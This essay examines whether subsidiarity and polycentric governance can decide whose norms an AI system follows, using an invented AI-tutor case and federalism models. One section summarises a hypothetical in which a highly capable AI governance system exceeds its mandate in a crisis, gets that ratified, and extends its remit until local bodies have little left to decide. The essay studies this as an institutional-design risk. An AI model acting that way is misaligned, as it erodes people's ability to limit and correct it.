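# Can subsidiarity and polycentricity decide whose norms an AI system follows? The indeterminacy and fragmentation objections

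## What the two principles say and what they are asked to settle

A few companies train the AI systems that people use across most of the world, and those people disagree about what a chatbot may say on religion, sex or the government, which requests it should refuse, and how it should talk to a child. An AI norm is a rule or expectation about what an AI system should say, refuse or do in a given setting. When communities with opposed norms use the same system, someone has to decide which norms it follows. Norm authority is the standing to set or change an AI norm and have others follow it.

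If everyone could accept a single set of norms, people would not have to decide whose norms an AI system follows. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt that anyone will find such a set. They use the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a "thick" morality, the dense web of practices particular to a culture, and argue that reducing it to universal principles loses much of its meaning. If they are right, people who disagree about AI norms also need to settle who may choose them, and for whom.

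Two principles from political theory and law might help decide whose norms an AI system follows. Subsidiarity is the principle that authority belongs by default to the lowest or closest level able to handle a matter, and moves up only for good reason. Polycentric governance is rule by several formally independent centres of authority whose remits overlap. Several proposals for governing AI now draw on these principles.

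A case from February 2026 illustrates what the two principles would have to settle. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that the American company OpenAI was working with the Emirati conglomerate G42 on a version of ChatGPT for government use, tuned to the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project told him that the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer its global version in the country, but would withhold content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users when it did so.

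On the same day, OpenAI also reserved some final decisions for itself. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), it said that the red lines in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, apply in every deployment. It also said that in products it offers directly to consumers, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. A version built for a government's own use is not clearly such a product, so the company's published rules leave some doubt about who would decide what the Emirati chatbot says.

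### Subsidiarity in Catholic teaching and in European law

Pope Pius XI gave subsidiarity its modern form in the encyclical *Quadragesimo anno* (1931). He worried that the associations which once stood between the person and the government had nearly died out, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State", and that the state was overwhelmed by the burdens it had taken over from them. His principle has a negative part, that it is an injustice to assign to a higher association "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do", and a positive part, that every social activity ought to help the members of the social body and never destroy or absorb them.

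In *Subsidiarity*, an article on local government, Drew and Grant treat both parts as obligations. They note that the most common account derives the word from the Latin *subsidium*, a term for reserve troops. Such help comes when it is really needed, and the helper should try to make it unnecessary as quickly as possible.

Subsidiarity still allows large bodies to act. Pius XI conceded that changed conditions had put many things beyond the reach of small associations, and he reserved "directing, watching, urging, restraining" for the state, as necessity demands. Supporters and opponents of state intervention can therefore quote nearly the same passage.

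The European Union's version is narrower and has the form of a legal test. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, part of the treaty's *Common Provisions*, applies outside the areas in which the Union has exclusive competence. There the Union may act only if, and only so far as, two conditions hold:

- the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether centrally, regionally or locally;
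- the Union can better achieve them, because of the action's scale or effects.

Both conditions are necessary. If the member states already do a job well enough, the Union may not take it over merely because it would do the job better. The subsidiarity test applies only after the test of conferral, the principle that the Union has only the powers its members have given it. Subsidiarity therefore governs how the Union uses a power and does not create one. National parliaments monitor compliance, and courts have had to work out what the conditions mean in practice.

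The two forms differ in whom they cover. Pius XI had in mind guilds, professions and voluntary associations as much as tiers of government, and Drew and Grant add families and churches. Article 5(3) concerns the Union and its member states. Barber (2005), in *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity*, reads the European principle as being about democratic institutions and which individuals to include in decisions on the use of public power. He argues that people who could not accept the Catholic version can still endorse the European one. The two forms also differ in their grounds. On Drew and Grant's account, the Catholic principle is justified because some tasks properly belong to some bodies, regardless of outcomes, whereas the treaty test is based entirely on outcomes. Article 5(3) also contains nothing like the Catholic duty to help.

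This difference matters for AI. Under the Catholic form of subsidiarity, a mother who objects to what a chatbot tells her child can argue that the family can handle this, so others should leave it to the family and help where it struggles. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union gives her no argument against the company, because neither she nor the company is a tier of government.

The versions share, roughly, a rebuttable presumption for the more local unit, which puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralize. Follesdal, in the book *Subsidiarity*, takes this as the core of the principle. Philosophers attack the principle mainly over whether assigning that burden also settles who wins the argument.

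### Polycentric governance

The political use of the term "polycentricity" comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers around 1960 complained that metropolitan areas had too many governments to be governed effectively, with duplicated functions and overlapping jurisdictions. They proposed merging these governments into one large unit, an arrangement nicknamed "Gargantua".

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), thought the diagnosis premature. Many formally independent centres of decision-making could still work as a system if they took each other into account, made contracts and cooperated, or had some way to resolve their conflicts. For the last condition, the original has "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", as Tufts University's *Polycentrism* quotes it, while a later reprint has "mediating mechanisms". The change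 matters because a central mechanism sounds like an authority above the parties, at least during the dispute, and a mediator need not be one.

Ostrom and colleagues base their argument on scale. Every public good has its own public, the people it affects. The public for a playground is a neighbourhood, but the public for clean air can be much larger. Pasadena could not clean its own air because the weather and traffic that produced the smog extended well beyond the city. Counties set up air pollution control districts, but these also proved too small, and the state of California took on a growing role. Ostrom and colleagues recognized that polycentric systems have trouble with spillovers, the effects of one community's rule on people outside that community. A town gains little by paying in full for a clean-up that mostly benefits its neighbours, and it can always excuse itself by pointing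 out that they have not acted either.

The centres therefore need somewhere to take their disputes. When water suppliers in southern California fought over shared underground basins, they went to the state courts, whose rulings came to supply much of the region's water policy. Ostrom and colleagues observed that appeals to a higher level tend to centralize control, and that the threat of an appeal pushes local bodies towards agreement but also narrows what each can choose for itself.

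In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom admitted that the earlier article had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another. Michael Polanyi, from whom he took the term, had made such rules part of the idea. With that correction, the concept has three elements: independent centres, overlapping remits and some shared rules for settling conflicts. Ostrom added that in a polycentric political system, no single office holds an ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force.

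Polycentricity began as a way to explain how a messy arrangement functions. The 1961 article expressly declined to judge in advance whether many jurisdictions work better than one. By 1972 Ostrom said that democratic societies depend on substantial elements of polycentricity. That is a reason to have several centres, but it doesn't show that any particular centre should prevail in a particular dispute. People who cite the concept to give a community the final say over a chatbot are going further than its inventors did.

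Subsidiarity ranks levels of authority and favors the lowest one that can do the job, whereas polycentric governance accepts several authorities over the same people at the same time and need not rank them. Ostrom used the example of policing, where the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local forces, because each may serve a different community of interest. But if two bodies with valid claims to authority issue incompatible orders, a polycentric arrangement needs a tie-breaking rule to determine which one prevails.

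### Who could claim authority over an AI norm

The candidates are a mixed group:

- the user, who may simply want a straight answer;
- the family, above all when the user is a child;
- the school or firm that deploys the system and has its own purposes for it;
- the online community, such as a forum with rules about machine-written posts;
- the city;
- the state or province within a federation;
- the nation, with its laws on speech, privacy and much else;
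- the international body, such as the European Union or a human rights court;
- the developer, which trains the model and writes its default rules. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls that document its "formal framework for model behavior".

Some of these candidates fit inside one another. A user usually lives in a city, the city lies in a province, the province in a nation, and the nation may belong to an international body. The others do not fit into this series. A forum with members in forty countries could rank below Estonia because it has fewer members, or above it because it reaches across more borders. The developer is even harder to place. It is subject to the law of its home country, but its defaults reach users nearly everywhere. It is remote from those users, yet only it can retrain the model. Subsidiarity needs an order from lower to higher, and half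 the candidates have no settled place in one. Polycentric governance avoids this problem because it does not require such an order.

Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, separates the features that make a body a candidate for authority from the reasons for giving it a particular power. He points out that a province and a city might both have a claim to control language policy on grounds of self-determination, and another principle is then needed to choose between them. The same holds for a school and a family that both have good reason to care what a chatbot tells a twelve-year-old.

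### Two objections and a test

The indeterminacy objection is that a principle supports opposite allocations of authority even when people apply it in good faith to agreed facts. Critics raise it mainly against subsidiarity, because opposing sides can emphasize either what the local body can do or what it cannot, and the principle includes no rule for weighing the two.

The fragmentation objection is that dividing authority among many bodies creates accountability gaps and regulatory gaps. An accountability gap is a harm for which it is unclear who must answer, so no body can be made to explain itself and bear consequences. A regulatory gap is a matter that several bodies could govern but none does. The objection applies mainly to polycentric governance and is close to what the reformers of 1960 said about Los Angeles.

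Judging either objection requires a standard of success. A reasonable one is the decision test: a principle decides a dispute if, once the facts are agreed, it rules out an answer that some party defends, and does so without relying on a further value. The test assumes agreement on the facts to set aside disputes that better information would end. It excludes further values because almost any principle will produce a verdict if enough is added to it.

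Subsidiarity can rule out an answer without help from any other value. OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Suppose, for illustration, that the company preferred one teaching sequence for every country while an Estonian school wanted its own. Both agree that the aim is for pupils to learn the Estonian curriculum, that the school can set the sequence competently, and that its choice leaves nobody outside the school worse off. Subsidiarity then rules out the company's answer. This result depends on the shared aim. If both had wanted uniformity across countries, no single school could have achieved it, and the presumption in favor of the school would have given way to the company.

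In an example from Albergotti, a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user there who asks ChatGPT about gay rights sees a notice that the request violates local law. Everyone agrees on what the law says, what the answer would have contained and who would have read it. The user argues that she is the lowest level and is able to decide what she reads. The government replies that no individual can maintain a public morality alone, that the nation is the smallest body that can, and that the government is closer to its citizens than a company in San Francisco. A human rights body might answer that everyone is owed the freedom to seek information and that a censoring government cannot be trusted to secure it, so a higher level has to decide.

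All three are sound subsidiarity arguments, given their aims. Choosing between them means deciding whether liberty or public morality counts for more, and the test does not allow appeal to that further value. Polycentric governance does not settle the dispute either. It would reject a claim by any of the three parties to be the sole authority over everything, but none of them needs to claim that much to win. OpenAI's plan to withhold the content and tell the user about it works as a kind of tie-breaking rule, but neither principle produced it.

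## The argument that subsidiarity can support either level

Americans have used subsidiarity to argue both for and against federal action. Around the 2000 presidential election, supporters of George W. Bush cited the principle as a reason to shrink federal programs. Marvin Olasky, one of his advisers, wrote that help should come first from families, then from churches and other community organizations, then from the city, the county, the state and finally the federal government. Vischer, in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of Governance* (2001), objected that this was only half of the Catholic teaching. He argued that in some areas of law, the principle's own aims require an active federal role.

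The indeterminacy objection needs cases in which both sides apply subsidiarity correctly and still disagree. It proves little that both sides quote the principle, since people misuse most principles. Da Silva argues in a 2023 article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence* that such cases are normal. His subject is how a country divides final decisions among its governments. He defines a body as having authority over a matter when it can decide that matter without another body replacing its decision or fining it. The question of who has the final say also arises, on a smaller scale, for the settings of an AI system.

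### A religious school's AI tutor

In an invented case, a religious school gives its pupils an AI tutor made by a foreign company. A fifteen-year-old girl asks the tutor how contraception works. The school teaches that contraception is wrong, and wants the tutor to decline and send her to her parents. Her parents share the faith but would rather she got a plain answer. The town council, which runs the local clinic, wants the tutor to answer and add the clinic's address. The national education ministry wants every tutor in every school to give the same short factual account. The developer can set the tutor to do any of these.

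They all agree on the facts. The school can write and maintain whatever rule it likes for its tutor. The ministry's account is accurate, and a national rule would lead to somewhat fewer unplanned pregnancies. It would also make it harder for the school to pass on its faith.

### Being a candidate and having a power

Da Silva's argument starts from his distinction between being a candidate for authority and having a claim to a particular power. The tutor case has several candidates. The school belongs to a community with its own way of life, the parents are responsible for this child, and the council and the ministry answer to voters. These are good reasons to let each of them decide some things, but they don't establish that any one of them should decide what the tutor says about contraception.

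Da Silva finds the same gap in health policy. Some federations leave health care to the provinces so that communities can govern themselves, and others centralize it to coordinate services. Both choices look legitimate in their settings, although provinces and national governments have much the same general features everywhere. He also thinks people who campaign for more city powers often overlook the gap. They show that cities qualify for authority for the same reasons as provinces, but not which powers a city should have.

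He is interested in subsidiarity because it is one of the few principles that address how to allocate particular powers. He says that to succeed, it must give concrete guidance that people can accept on reflection, account for at least some of the ways real countries divide power, and keep its characteristic presumption in favor of the closest level. He also wants it to cover whole subjects, such as education, as well as single issues, such as whether to close one park.

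### "Closest" and "most affected"

If "closest" means geographically closest, cities should have a presumptive claim to most powers, and neighbourhoods perhaps a better one. Yet most federations give cities no constitutional powers and can take back any powers they delegate to them. Da Silva calls a presumption that governments overturn this often "barely a presumption".

A defender of cities can reply that the governments are wrong. Da Silva answers that the defender must then explain, in terms of subsidiarity, what is wrong with the existing arrangements. This part of his argument matters less for AI norms, where there is hardly any settled practice to explain.

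Replacing "closest" with "most affected" does not remove the difficulty. Da Silva describes a park that belongs to a province, lies inside a city and draws most of its visitors from the suburbs. If someone proposes to close it during an epidemic, the "most affected" criterion does not settle whether the province, the city or the suburbs should decide. Commuters raise a similar problem. They use the city's roads, which might entitle them to more say over road policy, but they pay no property tax there, which might entitle them to less. Even when the criterion does pick out a group, that group may not be the right one to decide. Where crime is higher in cities, criminal law arguably affects city-dwellers most, but Da Silva finds it implausible that each city should have first claim to control it.

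In the tutor case, the answer affects the girl more than anyone else. But a rule about such answers also affects the other pupils, the parents who chose the school for its teaching, and the taxpayers who pay for the clinic. The school would define the affected group as its own community, while the ministry would define it as the whole country, and both would be citing real effects.

### Five definitions and their winners

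Theorists have tried to make the principle more exact. Their definitions differ enough to change who controls the tutor.

On Follesdal's account, subsidiarity leaves a task with the more local unit unless a more central unit would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. If the objective is to prevent unplanned pregnancies, the task goes to the ministry on the agreed facts; if it is to pass on the faith, the task stays with the school. Follesdal acknowledges that accounts of subsidiarity yield specific conclusions only when the ultimate objectives are given, and that settling conflicts among authorities would require an authoritative ordering of those objectives.

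Ran Hirschl, a constitutional scholar whom Da Silva quotes, describes subsidiarity as a norm that favors keeping power with local authorities or giving it to them, and leaves out efficiency. That points to the town council, which neither the school nor the ministry had in mind.

In a book published after his article on subsidiarity's modesty, Barber says that the principle allocates powers to "the states containing the people who will be affected". He applies it to the division of public power, so the school is not a candidate and the choice is between the council and the ministry. That choice depends on whether one counts only the effects on the pupils and the clinic, or also those on the pupils' future partners and everyone who pays for the health service. Follesdal classes the idea that affected people should decide as an alternative to subsidiarity, and names Barber among those who use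 "subsidiarity" in that sense. The two scholars may therefore be defining different principles.

John Finnis, a legal philosopher who writes in the Catholic tradition, gives a definition of subsidiarity that Da Silva also quotes. Under this definition, lower bodies that serve their members have rightful authority to govern them, and a higher body commits an injustice if it takes over that authority. Da Silva reads him as holding that communal goods are important enough to justify subsidiarity even when it is somewhat less efficient. On that reading, the extra pregnancies would not be enough to defeat the school's claim to authority. But the ministry can accept the definition and still deny that the school *rightly* has authority over this lesson, or that silence serves the girl.

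Maria Cahill's *Theorizing subsidiarity* (2017) replaces lower and higher levels with primary and subsidiary units. It uses an imaginary association, the Good Fight Club, to work out how these units should treat each other. Primary units have the first claim to decide, and Da Silva notes that even a boxing club can be one. If a boxing club qualifies, a religious school and a family surely do too. The ministry would have a supporting role. But the girl's parents and her school disagree, and calling both primary does not rank one above the other.

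| Definition | Who decides what the tutor says | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Follesdal: the local unit, unless a central one achieves the objectives more effectively | The ministry if the objective is fewer unplanned pregnancies, the school if it is passing on the faith | Which objective counts |
| Hirschl: local authorities | The town council | Treating only governments as authorities |
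| Barber: the democratic unit that contains the people affected | The council or the ministry | How far one traces the effects |
| Finnis: the self-governing association that serves its members | The school or the parents | Whose authority over this lesson is rightful |
| Cahill: the primary unit | The school or the parents | Which primary unit the question belongs to |

The facts are the same in every row. Someone who wants a particular body to win can usually find a respectable definition that favors it, but needs a reason from outside the definitions to prefer that one. In *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity* (2017), Dominic Burbidge sees a contradiction in how people use the principle. They invoke it to respect a local body's ability to decide for itself, but they need a further account of which body should decide, and they treat that disputed account as neutral.

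The girl doesn't get to decide in any row. She would only under a version of subsidiarity that treats the individual as the most local unit. Follesdal comes nearest to this, since he prefers what he calls person-promoting versions, which judge authorities by what they do for individuals. He criticizes versions that mainly shield local groups from interference, because they include no "quality control" on how those groups treat people. He also concedes that person-promoting versions give weaker support to subsidiarity. Giving more weight to the girl's interests makes it less important that the school is local.

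### "Cannot act" and "would act better"

A presumption also needs a rule for when it can be overridden. Da Silva points out that Follesdal's condition has two readings. On the necessity reading, the central body may act only if the local one cannot do the job. On the effectiveness reading, the central body may act whenever it would do the job better. European law requires both conditions to be met before the Union may act, but many people who use subsidiarity do not say which reading they mean.

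The readings give opposite results for the tutor. The school can explain contraception, since it has teachers and textbooks, and its tutor will answer as soon as someone changes the setting. So if the ministry may intervene only when the school *cannot* act, it may not intervene here. But it may if it only has to act *better* than the school, and better means fewer unplanned pregnancies.

An intermediate case is a school that can teach the subject but refuses to. Canadian constitutional law has not clearly settled whether unwillingness counts as inability. If it does, the decision again goes to the ministry, and the school keeps its authority only as long as it makes the choice the ministry would have made.

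Even on the necessity reading, the ministry can still defend its case by describing the task as ensuring that every child in the country knows how contraception works, which no single school can do. But the agreed facts also fit a description of the task as deciding what a school's own tutor says, and any school can do that.

On the effectiveness reading, the presumption is often easy to defeat, since larger bodies tend to have more money and staff. Da Silva therefore argues that a principle with a local presumption can centralize power. Daniel Weinstock, a political philosopher, suggested to him in conversation that the principle's decentralizing tendency is a matter of presentation. Economists have modeled the trade-off between the gains from central action and the value of local variety, but the definitions don't specify by how much the ministry must outperform the school.

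The necessity reading can also centralize power. Da Silva and Weinstock note in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that most definitions protect a local unit only if it is capable of handling the matter. If few local bodies can show that they are capable, power moves to a higher level. In the invented case, the school is assumed to be capable. A real school with no technical staff might fail this condition at the outset because it could not check how its tutor answers a few thousand awkward questions.

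### The values that do the work

The bare presumption gives little guidance. The usual reasons for it, which Da Silva reviews, give more, but none of them consistently favors the closest body.

The democratic argument is that people should decide in the group where their votes count most. City voters often lose to rural voters in provincial and national elections, including on matters that particularly affect cities, so they have a real complaint. But national minorities within a state have a similar complaint, and it does not establish which powers either group should get.

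Da Silva thinks local knowledge is a better guide, at least for single issues. A city may know best where to put testing sites for a virus this month, but that does not mean it should run health policy, and its knowledge may be out of date by next year. He says he does not even know how to judge claims about who knows more about a whole subject such as health. In the tutor case, both sides have relevant knowledge, the school about its pupils and the ministry about what happens to pupils who get no answer.

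The school's best argument is that distinctive local values justify a community's control over matters that bear on its culture. Da Silva accepts this argument for cultural policy but doubts that it could justify control over all education, because education also affects the wider society.

The argument from protection against tyranny is that regional bodies that command their members' loyalty can resist an overbearing central government. They can do so only if there are few of them and each is fairly strong, so the argument supports giving power to provinces and counts against giving it to every small group. A large network of religious schools might qualify, but a single school would not. The girl may also need more protection from her school than from the ministry.

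Da Silva then argues that if one of these values favors the school, that value is already the reason for the decision, and citing subsidiarity as well adds nothing. If the value instead favors the ministry, a presumption for the school would push the decision towards the wrong body, judged by the value that was supposed to justify the presumption. He concludes that in either case people should argue directly about democracy, knowledge or local interests and leave subsidiarity out of it.

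This dilemma is hard to escape, but it supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than Da Silva's. Many useful rules are redundant in his sense. A speed limit adds no reason beyond safety and travel time, but because it sets a number, drivers don't have to weigh the two again on every road. Subsidiarity would be useful in the same way if it specified how much better than the school the ministry must do before taking over the decision, but none of the five definitions does.

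Trevor Latimer's "Against Subsidiarity" (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2018) criticizes the presumption for local control, mainly the version from European law. In Da Silva's summary of the critique, the main arguments for that presumption face empirical challenges and depend on circumstances that can change, and other arrangements may guard against tyranny better than local power does.

Latimer's empirical point weakens the case for a local default most when the facts are agreed. If that case is that small bodies usually know more, or usually treat people better, then the default is a generalization that helps only until someone examines the particular case. Everyone in the tutor dispute already knows what the school and the ministry would each achieve, so what schools usually achieve is irrelevant. This criticism does not apply to Finnis's version, which does not rest on results. But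 its defenders must show that the school's authority is rightful, which the ministry disputes.

### Does a presumption still settle something?

Defenders of subsidiarity can reply that a presumption only has to settle who bears the burden of proof, not which level prevails. Suppose nobody knew whether a national rule would reduce pregnancies. The ministry would have to prove that it would, and because it could not, the school would keep control of its tutor. Under the opposite presumption, the ministry would win on the same evidence, so the presumption alone would change the outcome.

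Da Silva answers that people first need a reason to adopt the presumption. He doubts, for instance, that opponents of city control over immigration should have to disprove the city's claim. A country could just as well adopt the opposite default, and Follesdal lists a rebuttable preference for central authority among the alternatives to subsidiarity. Anyone who prefers the local default has to defend it by appealing to democracy, local knowledge or one of the other values.

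He is right that a presumption cannot justify itself, but he underestimates how useful it is once people have adopted it. Disputes about AI norms often depend on facts that nobody has established, such as how a particular kind of answer affects teenagers. The presumption settles who keeps control in the meantime. In the decision test, the facts are taken as agreed, which excludes such disputes and leaves the presumption only ties to break. The presumption could not break the tie between the girl's parents and her school unless someone first showed that one of them was closer to the question.

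A burden of proof also needs a judge to decide whether someone has met it. Da Silva (2025), in *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, agrees with the political theorist Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli that subsidiarity can govern only a polity "in which ultimate arbitral authority is settled". A national court can require the ministry to meet its burden, but the school and a foreign developer may have no judge whom both accept, in which case each decides for itself whether the other has made its case.

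### Does it help to structure the debate?

Some philosophers make the more modest claim that subsidiarity improves arguments about authority without settling them. Follesdal gives this view qualified support in an article that Da Silva and Weinstock summarize. He thinks the principle can "nudge more public, and more stringent justifications" out of those who hold power, but can also hide the values behind their decisions. In the tutor case, the ministry would have to explain publicly why the school's rule was not good enough.

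Da Silva regards these benefits as real but dependent on continuing debate, which countries rarely sustain about their constitutions. He would rather people argued openly about the underlying values, but he admits that appealing to subsidiarity can help those who do it. Indigenous communities in Canada used it to strengthen their claim to make their own matrimonial property law. Da Silva thinks it a shame that they needed to, since self-determination and individual rights already supported the claim, but he would not stop them from using the argument.

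His point about continuing debate is weaker for AI than for constitutions, because a school or a developer can change a tutor's settings without a constitutional amendment. The political theorist Jacob Levy, quoted in Da Silva's 2025 article, observes that subsidiarity calls for ongoing judgments about what each level "could and would do", and that these fit poorly with entrenched powers. They fit better with settings that people can revise every term. But even a well-conducted debate about the tutor would still have to end in a choice between the girl's knowledge and the school's teaching, and structuring the debate does not determine which to choose.

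### Does every principle have this problem?

Da Silva thinks subsidiarity has no recognizable moral reason of its own without the values it borrows. People disagree about what self-determination requires, but those who invoke it appeal to such a reason, that a people should be able to govern itself. Da Silva says he is not asking for a principle that everyone interprets the same way. Liberty and equality also need interpretation, and critics do not usually dismiss them for it.

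He concedes that his case would lose force if every principle for allocating authority had the same faults. According to Da Silva and Weinstock, Colin Rowe has since argued that sovereignty, centralization, the all-affected principle and several other rivals also leave unclear who should have authority over what.

That answers only the charge that subsidiarity is worse than its rivals. If none of these principles can determine who controls the tutor, the dispute remains unresolved. Rowe proposes that a group must need authority over a subject to meet specified needs, and must have "a collective, active, conceptualization" of that subject. If a religious community counts as the right sort of group, it could meet both conditions for sex education, and so could the nation.

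In a 2025 article, Da Silva proposes a better use for subsidiarity, one that also fits the tutor. He still thinks the principle fails when applied to the division of power among governments. But he argues that in relations between the state and groups such as churches, unions and universities, it can mark out, as no other concept does, where the state should leave alone a group that has a valid claim to authority over its members.

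He traces this use back to Johannes Althusius, a political thinker who held office in Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. For Althusius, a broader body could intrude on a narrower one only where people's needs made it necessary, and it had to argue for the intrusion in public. By that standard, the ministry could not override the school just because uniform rules are tidier. It would have to show that the girl's needs require it. Subsidiarity therefore excludes a weak reason for central control but not the ministry's strong one, because the two sides disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old needs this information from her school. The 2025 distinction also doesn't obviously cover the developer, which is neither a government nor an association that governs its own members.

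### When the higher level is an AI system

All of this assumes that people run the higher level. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if an AI system far more capable than any human institution ran it instead. In his hypothetical, the system has a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and people can suspend or replace it. He also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. He does not propose that anyone build such an arrangement. Rost declares that he directs an organization that studies this kind of governance.

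He divides subsidiarity into two strands. The efficiency strand puts authority at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The self-determination strand treats local self-government as valuable in itself. For problems that human institutions cannot handle, the efficiency strand supports giving authority to the AI system, and the difficulty is where to stop. Rost describes three ways in which its remit could grow:

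- legislatures see how well it performs and vote to give it more to do;
- it exceeds its mandate in a crisis, the intervention works, and they ratify it afterwards;
- the borders between subjects are vague, and a system that can see how one problem affects another has a reason to extend its work.

Even if every one of those votes were democratic, the lower levels could end up with little left to decide. The self-determination strand gives communities a reason to refuse, even when the AI system would produce better results. But they would need limits that hold even when the system can show that wider powers would be beneficial. Rost treats this as a hard problem of institutional design that enforceable boundaries and independent review might solve. He also sees polycentric governance as a counterweight, because several centres provide redundancy and room for experiment, which a single dominant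 tier would reduce.

Rost says that with such a capable system, the requirement to show that lower levels are unable to act becomes "trivially satisfied" for more and more problems. This is too quick, because a town can still be able to run its schools even if the system would run them better. Rost's conclusion follows directly on the effectiveness reading, but on the necessity reading superior performance alone does not justify transferring any authority.

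The necessity reading might still weaken over time, because people tend to expect more as better options become available. Schools that seemed adequate for decades could look negligent once an AI system ran the next town's schools and taught children there twice as much.

A milder form of the problem could arise without a superhuman system. Suppose the developer's tutor became better than any teacher at judging what a particular fifteen-year-old should hear and when. The efficiency strand would then favor leaving such judgments to the developer's model rather than to the school or the ministry. The school could reply that it would rather make its own decisions, even if they were somewhat worse. Someone would still have to decide how much worse they could get before the school lost that right, and the two strands of subsidiarity conflict on that question.

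## What formal models show about levels and overlap

None of the five definitions of subsidiarity specifies how much better a higher level must perform before it takes a decision away from a lower one. Economists who study federal systems have a formula for this. Other scholars have modeled what happens when several bodies could deal with the same problem, which bears on the fragmentation objection.

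### The decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralization theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He compared local governments that each provide the amount of a public good their residents want with a central government that provides the same amount everywhere. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarizes the result as showing that local provision is at least as good as central provision if there are no spillovers or economies of scale.

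If two towns want the same amount of parkland, a uniform amount suits both, and it doesn't matter who provides it. If they want different amounts, any uniform amount is wrong for at least one of them, while two local governments can each provide the amount their town wants. Deciding separately harms neither town, because neither town's choice affects the other and a larger provider would not be cheaper.

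When there are spillovers, someone has to weigh them against the losses from a uniform rule. Suppose two provinces rate rules for how a chatbot handles teenagers' questions about drugs on a scale from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (refuse everything). The western province wants a 3 and the eastern wants a 7, so their ideals are *d* = 4 apart. Each province's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants.

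A common rule at the midpoint, 5, is *d*/2 from each province's ideal, so each province loses *d*²/4, which is 4. Under separate rules, each province gets the rule it wants but bears a spillover loss *s*, because teenagers cross the border and pass on what the chatbot told them. Separate rules are better when *s* is less than *d*²/4, so the provinces should have separate rules if *s* is 3 and a common rule if *s* is 5.

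Once the provinces had agreed on *d* and *s*, and on keeping their total losses low, the formula would settle their argument, which the definitions of subsidiarity did not do for the religious school's AI tutor. The provinces would argue about the measurements instead, because they would have to express *d* and *s* in the same unit. That means deciding how many leaked answers are as bad as one extra point of unwanted strictness.

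They would also have to agree on what counts as a spillover. If an eastern teenager takes a dangerous dose after reading a western friend's answer, that clearly counts. It is less clear whether it counts when an eastern parent is upset that western teenagers can get such answers at all.

Suppose a province's disapproval of its neighbour's rule does count, and each province cares *k* times as much about that rule as about its own. Under separate rules, each province's loss is *kd*². Under a common rule halfway between what the two want, each province's loss is (1 + *k*)*d*²/4. Separate rules are therefore better whenever *k* is below one third, and the distance *d* between the provinces no longer matters. The answer depends on how much weight a community may give to its disapproval of what its neighbours do, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that.

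The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose nine tenths of the people live in the east and *s* is 3. The common rule with the lowest average loss is then 6.6, which gives each easterner a loss of 0.16 and each westerner a loss of 12.96. The average is 1.44, less than 3, so the formula favors the common rule, even though the westerners lose over four times as much as they would under separate rules. Someone who thinks a minority should not have to bear that loss can accept the arithmetic but is rejecting the aim of minimizing average loss.

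In *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, Koethenbuerger (2008) reexamined Oates's problem and found that greater spillovers can reduce the advantage of central provision. The effect depends on how much each arrangement spends on public goods.

### Agreement without a central authority

In *Making Sense of Subsidiarity*, Begg, Cremer and colleagues (1993), a group of ten economists, applied this kind of reasoning to the European Community to try to work out what the new subsidiarity clause in the Maastricht Treaty could mean in economic terms. Their conclusions differed even within water policy. They found Community rules on drinking water quality inconsistent with subsidiarity, but saw a better case for a Community role in dealing with pollution of the Rhine, where the spillovers between countries are significant.

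They also distinguished coordination from centralization, since countries can sometimes agree on a rule and each carry it out at home. On their account, a central authority is necessary only when coordination is desirable and the countries' promises to coordinate are not credible.

The two provinces show why credibility matters. Let *k* be one half. Each province then loses 8 under separate rules and 6 under the common rule, so both would sign an agreement to use 5. But if the west signs and then returns to 3, its loss falls to 2 while the east's rises to 12. The east has the same temptation. A province that expects its neighbour to cheat also does better by cheating, so both end up back at a loss of 8.

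For an AI norm, the developer could make the agreement credible, because it controls the settings in both provinces and could refuse to change either province's settings without the other's consent. The provinces would still choose the rule, but they would have to trust the developer to enforce it.

### What happens when a legislature sets the common rule

In Oates's model, a well-meaning planner chooses the uniform level. *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) replaces the planner with a legislature of locally elected representatives. Because the districts share the cost of public spending, they come into conflict in the legislature, each wanting more for itself at the others' expense.

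They also dropped the assumption that a central government has to treat every district alike. In the 1999 working paper behind the article, Besley and Coate point out that without this assumption, a benevolent planner could give each district what it wants and also account for spillovers. Centralizing would then always be attractive, so any argument for local control has to rest on how central politics works.

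The working paper describes a range of legislatures between two extremes. At the uncooperative extreme, the representative who gains power serves only his own district, and nobody knows in advance which district that will be. At the cooperative extreme, the representatives maximize their joint benefit. Voters anticipate this and, when spillovers are small, elect people who want more public spending than the voters themselves want, so the legislature overspends.

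Both problems change Oates's result. In his analysis, when two districts are identical, central provision is at least as good as local provision, whatever the level of spillovers. Besley and Coate found that local provision is better when spillovers are small, and that central provision is better only above a critical level of spillovers. That level is higher when the legislature is less cooperative. In their simulations, it is higher still when the districts differ, and in some cases central provision is never better.

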